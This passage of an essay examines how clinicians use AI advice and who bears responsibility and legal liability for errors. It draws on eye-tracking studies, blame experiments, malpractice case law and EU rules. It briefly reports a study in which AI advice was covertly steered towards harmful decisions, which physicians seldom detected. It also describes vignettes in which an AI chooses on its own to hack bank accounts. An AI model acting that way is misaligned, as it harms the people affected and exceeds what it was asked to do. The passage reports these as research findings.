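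Explanations on the screen may not help much. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19 physicians in what appears to be the same experiment. They fixed their eyes on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations beside it.

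The sample was too small to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could hardly have helped a physician tell the two apart. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately used extreme errors and expect physicians to follow borderline errors more often.

Newer evidence supports this. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians read neurocritical-care cases accompanied by AI advice. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had steered the advice towards one, and 2.0% of the time otherwise. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

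The physicians in London let only 17% of the unsafe recommendations through. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one experiment used mannequins and extreme doses, while the other used written cases and deliberately misleading advice. But they suggest that a physician who reliably catches obviously wrong advice may still follow harmful advice that looks sensible.

An AI's good record can also make its rare errors harder to catch. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI seldom errs, and may rely on it too much under time pressure or a heavy workload. The London physicians knew they were in an experiment and had one patient at a time, which is very different from working a night shift after seeing 200 sound recommendations in a row.

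### Accepting part of the advice

The simulated clinician either accepts a recommendation or replaces it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found that real clinicians often do something in between. In the study, 24 intensive-care clinicians were given records of real sepsis patients, and each made one decision without AI and three with advice from a model trained on past patients. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed substantially from what clinicians had usually done.

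From what the clinicians said as they worked, the researchers identified four patterns:

- Seven ignored the advice in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated, taking some parts of a recommendation and rejecting, adjusting or delaying others.
- Three either followed the advice or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were.
- Two accepted at least part of the advice every time.

Clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't, so much of the agreement would have occurred anyway, as with the judge in Dane County. The advice may still have influenced them in other ways. Their agreement with the usual choice of senior physicians fell from 63% to 50% when they saw the advice, though this difference could be due to chance. When they chose differently from the senior physicians, they usually didn't follow the AI completely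 either.

One clinician, for example, accepted the idea of a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. If a patient died during those hours, investigators would have trouble determining whether the clinician had overridden the AI. A replay would need to treat the drug, the dose and the timing as separate choices.

Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how the patient responds to having their legs raised. The sepsis simulator has no action for gathering it. At step 10, the reasonable response to a doubtful recommendation might have been to examine the patient again, and the 82% does not measure whether that would have led to vasopressors in time.

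Comparing a clinician with their colleagues is also an imperfect test, because normal practice can be wrong. Some participants rejected advice to start vasopressors because guidelines recommend giving fluids first. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the AI's advice was better, and that some evidence favours early vasopressors. If most clinicians would have rejected good advice, a clinician who also rejected it followed normal practice but may have missed a chance to save the patient. An inquiry can excuse that clinician and still recommend a change in practice.

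### Who answers for the AI's errors

Many safety policies assume that a clinician will catch the AI's mistakes. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in The BMJ, argues that this assumption moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. In practice, this means asking busy doctors to detect errors in systems whose workings they can't inspect.

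Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's output could lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it means reassuring the patient and documenting why no biopsy was done. If the AI turns out to be right after an override, the patient's treatment will have been delayed and the doctor may be liable.

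The doctor therefore has a personal reason to accept the AI's output even when it is probably wrong. Accepting it may put the patient through an unnecessary biopsy, but overriding it leaves written evidence against the doctor if the cyst is cancerous.

*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), a qualitative study, similarly argues that clinicians often lack both the expertise and the capacity to monitor an AI's performance. A legal and policy expert interviewed for the study compared relying on clinicians for this to sending everyone on a football team off the pitch except the goalkeeper.

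Experimental evidence supports this worry. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested a model that predicts a person's share of responsibility from the characteristics of the person, the system and the environment. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the responsibility participants took on and with how responsible they felt. The paper concludes that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a meaningful human contribution.

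The case for keeping clinicians answerable rests on what they can do for a patient that an AI can't. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A well-tested AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The guidelines don't settle the matter. The patient is stable and worries about bleeding on blood thinners after bad experiences.

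The doctor can ask about those experiences, take them into account and explain the decision afterwards. Pozzi and colleagues argue that a doctor who simply defers to an AI may be unable to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment, and patients are entitled to hear those reasons. They don't conclude that the doctor should always overrule the AI or always ask a colleague. The doctor and the AI might both be wrong, or each partly right. Working out why they disagree can reveal something about the patient.

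Many clinicians accept final responsibility for patients' outcomes. In British interviews and focus groups described in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), most participants said that clinicians should bear it, but they disagreed about how much responsibility the AI's developers and the hospital should share.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because having to explain a decision is different from being to blame for its result. The clinician at step 10 should be able to say why ventilation seemed reasonable. If the reasons are that the AI had been reliable, its advice fitted the patient's condition and there were two minutes to decide, the clinician has accounted for the decision. Investigators can then ask why there were only two minutes and whether anyone knew that the AI undervalued vasopressors.

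*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) proposes that developers be responsible for stating what the system is for, documenting its limits and testing updates. Hospitals would be responsible for buying it, testing it locally, training staff and monitoring results, and clinicians for interpreting its output for the patient in front of them. This seems fairer than making the clinician responsible for the whole system, since each party answers for things it can control.

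### Whom observers blame

People judging a failure may not divide responsibility this way. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave online participants short stories in which a person and an AI cause financial losses by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each one's blame from 0 to 100 and how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

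In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking and the AI obeys. Participants blamed the user much more than the AI, with average ratings of 87 and 47, even though they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user (24) as without the AI (22).

Both judgments shifted when the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. Participants blamed the AI (74) more than the user (50), and thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (19) than without the user (41). The gap between blame and counterfactual judgment thus occurs only when one party carries out the other's harmful instruction.

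Participants also treated people and AIs differently in the same role. When a person carried out the AI's order to hack, participants rated the person's blame at about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that carried out the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that observers see a person as freer to refuse.

That explanation would count against a clinician who accepts an AI's recommendation, because refusing bad advice is the clinician's job. But accepting medical advice isn't a crime, and these participants weren't mock jurors considering a doctor's case. Carro and Lagnado also cite Qiao and colleagues (2025), who found that people judged humans and AIs fairly similarly in healthcare.

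In another of their experiments, participants gave the user lower ratings when the story also described a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests, especially if the AI had chosen to hack on its own. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. If this carries over to hospitals, readers of an inquiry report that leaves out the developer could blame the clinician more.

### Facts the decision-maker did not have

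Observers may also judge a decision by what they learned later. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. A reviewer who knows that the patient died may think the warning signs at step 10 were obvious, and one who has also read the 82% figure may think vasopressors were the obvious answer.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tested a similar question with a simulated drive to work. The human knows about road closures and the AI knows which of several traffic spots are congested, but neither knows what the other knows. One of them starts driving, and partway through the AI asks the human who should drive the rest of the way. Fifty participants watched 16 trips, all of which ended too late, and rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 100.

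The researchers predicted the human's responsibility with the formula

$$r_H = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 E + \alpha_3 C + \alpha_4 E C.$$

Here $E$ is how strongly one would have expected the human to make the other choice, given what they believed at the time. $C$ is the probability that the other choice would have got them to work on time. The $\alpha$ values are weights fitted to the participants' ratings.

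The formula predicted the average ratings of the human well, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 16 trips, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model based only on how long the human drove. For the AI, driving time alone was the best predictor. But individuals varied a great deal. Driving time best predicted the ratings of the human for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full formula for only three. Participants also held the human more responsible than the AI overall, and more responsible when the choice had been wrong given the information available.

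The researchers made eight pairs of trips to isolate the effect of facts the human lacked. Both trips in a pair showed the same route, choice and late arrival. They differed only in whether certain traffic spots, unknown to the human, were congested, which determined whether the other choice would have succeeded. Participants gave the human about 6.5 more points of responsibility when the other choice would have succeeded. The 95% interval runs from −0.75 to 13.78, so the true effect could be zero or about twice the estimate.

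By Chockler and Halpern's definition, the human is equally to blame in both trips because the human's beliefs were the same. But the participants rated responsibility, and someone who takes that word to mean causal responsibility has good reason to consider whether the other choice would have worked. So rating the two trips differently is not necessarily a bias.

The experiment also doesn't measure hindsight bias directly, since every trip failed and participants always knew it. A direct test would give reviewers the sepsis record up to step 10 and tell only half of them that the patient died. If the reviewers who knew of the death rated it as more predictable, or the case for an override as stronger, the difference would show how much the outcome had influenced them.

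As a precaution, an inquiry can apply the same idea by asking some reviewers to judge the recommendation at step 10 from the record up to that point, before they learn of the death or the 82%. Mixing in records of patients who survived would help, because reviewers who receive only one case from an inquiry will guess how it ended.

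## What a court must decide and what must be recorded

If the sepsis patient's family sues the clinician for negligence, they must show that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework as common to the United States and Germany. Clinicians owe a duty of care to the patients they treat, so the dispute is usually about breach and causation.

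Breach depends on what a reasonably careful clinician would have done with the information available at step 10. The 82% figure uses the rest of the record, so it doesn't help decide breach, but it is relevant to causation, where courts start with the but-for test. The family has to prove both breach and causation, so a doctor is not liable if the patient would have died anyway, or if the doctor took reasonable care but another treatment would have worked.

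The finding on breach also determines which counterfactual to calculate. The court must ask what would have happened under reasonable care, which may differ from the treatment most likely to succeed. If every careful clinician would have given vasopressors, the relevant figure is 82%. But a careful clinician might only have examined the patient again, with a 60% chance that this would have led to vasopressors in time. If the patient would have died without vasopressors in time, the chance of avoiding the death is 60% of 82%, or about 49%.

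The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, faced a similar problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor failed to come to a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and his heart stopped. Putting a tube into his airway would have prevented this, but the doctor said she wouldn't have done so even if she had come. The judges accepted that a responsible doctor could have decided against the tube, so the claim failed.

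### What "more likely than not" requires

In English and American civil cases, the claimant normally must show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. If the court accepts an estimate of 82%, this standard is met. The family then receives full damages, not 82% of them, because the court treats a probable fact as established.

The 82% is the chance that the patient would have been alive at the recorded time of death, but damages depend on how long the patient would have lived. In the earlier example of a death in round 14, the chance of reaching round 20 was only about 60%. If that chance had been below 50%, the family would have shown that an override would probably have delayed the death, but not that the patient would probably have survived the treatment.

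German judges normally require something closer to practical certainty, so 82% may not persuade them. But if the clinician made a gross error of a kind that could cause such an injury, German law presumes that the error caused the injury, and the defence has to prove otherwise.

A range is harder for a court to use than a single probability. For the patient who died on treatment A, the two survival rates allow any probability from 50% to 100%. The claimant bears the burden of proof, so exactly 50% isn't enough. The claimant therefore wins under every compatible model except those that give exactly that figure.

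The range starts at 50% because the death rate on A, 60%, is exactly twice the 30% death rate on B. If A's death rate is more than twice B's, every compatible model gives a probability above 50%. Some American courts apply a similar test when someone becomes ill after exposure to a chemical, asking whether the exposure more than doubled the risk.

Failing that test does not show that the treatment probably made no difference. With survival rates of 65% and 70%, the probability that it made a difference could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. The rates alone can't prove the claim, but a laboratory test of the patient's bacteria might. Uncertainty about the survival rates also weakens the claim, because it can lower the bottom of the range, for example from 50% to 36%.

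### Claims for a lost chance

Under the ordinary rule, a claimant who shows a 51% probability of causation receives full damages, and one who shows 49% receives nothing. Some courts soften this rule by treating the lost chance of a better outcome as a harm in itself.

In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old injured his hip in a fall, and the hospital missed the injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him 25% of full damages for the disability. The House of Lords awarded nothing for the disability. They reasoned that the fall had already settled whether enough blood vessels survived, and that probably too few had. In the terms of the resilience model, $U$ already had its value when he reached the hospital, and that value was probably too low.

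Massachusetts's highest court took the other view in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). The patient had a 37.5% chance of surviving stomach cancer when his doctor negligently failed to diagnose it. The jury valued the full loss at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125. The court explained that, in general, the award should reflect the patient's chance of survival before the negligence minus the chance that remained afterwards.

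This calculation needs only forward-looking survival rates, which are the same under every compatible model. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's failure to refer a man with a lump under his arm reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, so the lost chance is 17 percentage points. But if such a patient died within the ten years, the probability that a prompt referral would have saved him could be anything from 23% to 56%. The result under the ordinary rule could therefore depend on an untestable choice of model.

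The House of Lords still rejected the claim, by three votes to two. Baroness Hale objected that defendants would want proportional damages in strong cases too, so a family that now receives full damages on an 82% probability might receive only 82% of them. Massachusetts limits this problem by reserving lost-chance claims for patients whose initial chance was below 50%.

For the sepsis patient, the lost chance would come from new simulations starting at step 10, not from the 82%.

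### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, juries usually decide whether a doctor breached the standard of care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how an AI's advice might affect that decision. American adults read about a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg). The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient.

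Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks and analyzed responses from the other 1,356. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

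| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |

The paper prints the German physicians' second rating as 60.07, which must be a misprint for 6.07.

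In 2020, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. Tacconelli and colleagues call the 2023 American results a replication. The order was the same, but the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in 2020.

At step 10, the clinician accepted advice to give an ordinary treatment. American participants rated this combination the most reasonable, so a jury might find no breach no matter how high the counterfactual estimate is.

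Radiologists who disagree with an AI may fare worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI. Participants considered two cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality, one a brain bleed and the other lung cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, report these results for the 1,334 participants:

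| Share siding with the patient or family | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. That may explain part of the result. But a warning from an AI is also a good reason to look at the scan again, so ignoring it could be a real failure of care. How serious that failure is depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. In a fifth condition, the researchers told participants that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong, and the participants judged the radiologist more leniently.

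*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment in which 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it without the AI. Reading the scan without the AI first also creates evidence of what the radiologist thought before seeing its result, which would help an inquiry find out whether the AI misled them.

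These participants read short summaries and did not hear competing experts or deliberate. They judged breach, and Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants that nobody disputed causation. The results therefore can't show how a jury would interpret the 82%.

### A claim against the AI's manufacturer in the EU

The family could also sue the company that made the AI. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so an AI in use before then stays under the older rules. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

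A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter when the evidence is thousands of lines of logs.

The directive also requires courts to make certain presumptions, which the manufacturer can rebut:

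- They presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- They presume causation if the claimant has established a defect and the harm is of a kind that typically results from it.
- They presume a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they would otherwise have to prove is likely.

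These presumptions can decide a case when the data allow a wide range of answers. Suppose the probability that a defect caused the death lies between 14% and 100%. Neither a claimant who has to prove causation nor a manufacturer who has to disprove it can do so from that range.

If the defect lies in the AI's training, the court needs the replay with a correctly trained AI, not the 82%, to decide causation. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the family by arguing that the clinician should have overridden the AI, because the directive rules out reductions for a third party's act or omission. A hospital that develops an AI for its own use counts as a manufacturer too.

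National law still governs negligence claims against clinicians. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices. Four of its articles bear on the inquiry at step 10:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically.
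- Article 14 requires a design that helps the people overseeing a system understand its limits, guard against over-reliance, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 adds that hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of an AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. A sepsis AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device would fall outside it.

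A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These duties could change again. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make medical device law the main regime for such products.

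Even when the logging duty applies, the logs may no longer exist when a family sues. The AI Act generally requires companies and hospitals to keep them for at least six months, but the Product Liability Directive gives a family three years to sue after they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. A court can only order a manufacturer to hand over evidence that the manufacturer still has.

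### Why the clinician is the easier defendant

English law gives families less help against manufacturers. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains that product claims in England and Wales rest on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's older directive. Software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under the Act. Even when software comes with hardware, courts assess the defect as of the time of supply, so they don't consider later updates.

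A claim against the clinician is cheaper and needs less evidence than one against the software company. The employer usually pays, because English law makes employers liable for their employees' negligence, but only after the court has found the clinician at fault. The clinician can seek a contribution from the software company, but would have to show that the company is also liable, and the company's contract may exclude such claims.

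Lawton and colleagues conclude that clinicians could absorb liability for the AI as a heat sink absorbs heat. They compare this with car crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. They expect that the driver would probably still be liable in countries with fault-based liability.

The EU directive only partly prevents this. It gives families another defendant, but they can still sue the clinician alone, and national law determines how the defendants share the cost.

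Lawton and colleagues would rather have the AI show the predicted result of each treatment than recommend one, so that the clinician and patient decide together. They argue that clinicians should feel more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understand and control. If a sepsis patient is too ill to talk, the clinician would have to rely on the predictions and on what relatives know of the patient's wishes.

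### What a replay needs from the record

A hospital that wants to be able to replay a case has to store more than the treatment and the outcome.

| Record | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The patient's state as displayed in each round | Abduction: the analyst can't tell what the AI and the clinician were responding to, or infer the noise in their choices. |
| The recommendation and its alternatives, with the AI's scores | Action: the analyst can't tell whether the clinician accepted or overrode the AI, or which alternatives the AI considered. |
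| The model version and settings | Prediction: the analyst can't work out what this AI would have recommended after the override. |
| The time of acceptance or override | Action: the analyst may test an override that would have come too late to change the treatment. |
| The reason for acceptance or override | Abduction: the analyst may miss a bedside sign that influenced the clinician and also predicted the outcome. |
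| Later recommendations, reviews and patient states | Abduction: the analyst can't infer the noise in later rounds, so the replay becomes an ordinary forecast after step 10. |

The analyst also needs the later recommendations and reviews to divide the effect between the clinician and the AI, because the mixed world combines recorded actions with replayed ones.

The displayed state can differ from the patient's actual condition. The result of a blood sample taken at step 10 may not appear on the screen until step 12. The replay needs that result to model the patient from step 10, but the clinician and the AI could respond to it only from step 12. The record must therefore include both the time the sample was taken and the time the result appeared.

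Someone has to preserve a working copy of the model, because the version number isn't enough if the manufacturer has since deleted that version. Without a working copy, the analyst will have to guess how the model would have responded to a patient it was never run on.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, supports advice that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving a reason other than that it came from the AI. It cites an opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. For a replay, the reason has to be specific, such as "mottled skin, cold hands" rather than "clinical judgement", so that the analyst can identify a factor that the chart left out.

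Even a complete record of this case doesn't supply the transition probabilities, so the hospital also has to keep the records of many other patients, including those who recovered.

### Who should answer for the judgment

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) argues that a trace of who contributed what can inform decisions about accountability but can't settle them. In one of Ye's examples, a scientist reviewing a colleague's paper uses AI only to polish criticisms they worked out themselves. Another submits criticisms that an AI wrote and that they couldn't defend. A reviewer might also check an AI's criticism, come to agree with it, and adopt it. The trace would show that the criticism came from the AI, but not whether the reviewer had made the judgment their own.

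The same is true at step 10. Two clinicians might accept the recommendation after looking at the same screen for 90 seconds. One has compared it with the patient's condition and agrees with it, while the other has 11 patients waiting and trusts the AI. Their logs could be identical. Even if an investigator could tell which clinician had made the comparison, someone would still have to decide whether the second clinician or the hospital that assigned so many patients was responsible for the lack of attention. That depends on the duties each of them had.

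Ye proposes that institutions decide in advance which judgments a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. In a hospital, one of these could be the decision to start ventilation. But if only clinicians had to sign for such judgments, the policy would formalize their existing role as liability sinks. Someone at the manufacturer should also have to sign for the decision to release an AI that undervalues vasopressors, and someone at the hospital for how much time clinicians get to review its advice.

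More detailed records may also make people less candid. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might see it as laziness. Clinicians who expect lawyers to read their reasons may choose the safest wording, or give the same reason every time. The analyst would then have every field filled in but still not know why the clinician accepted the recommendation.
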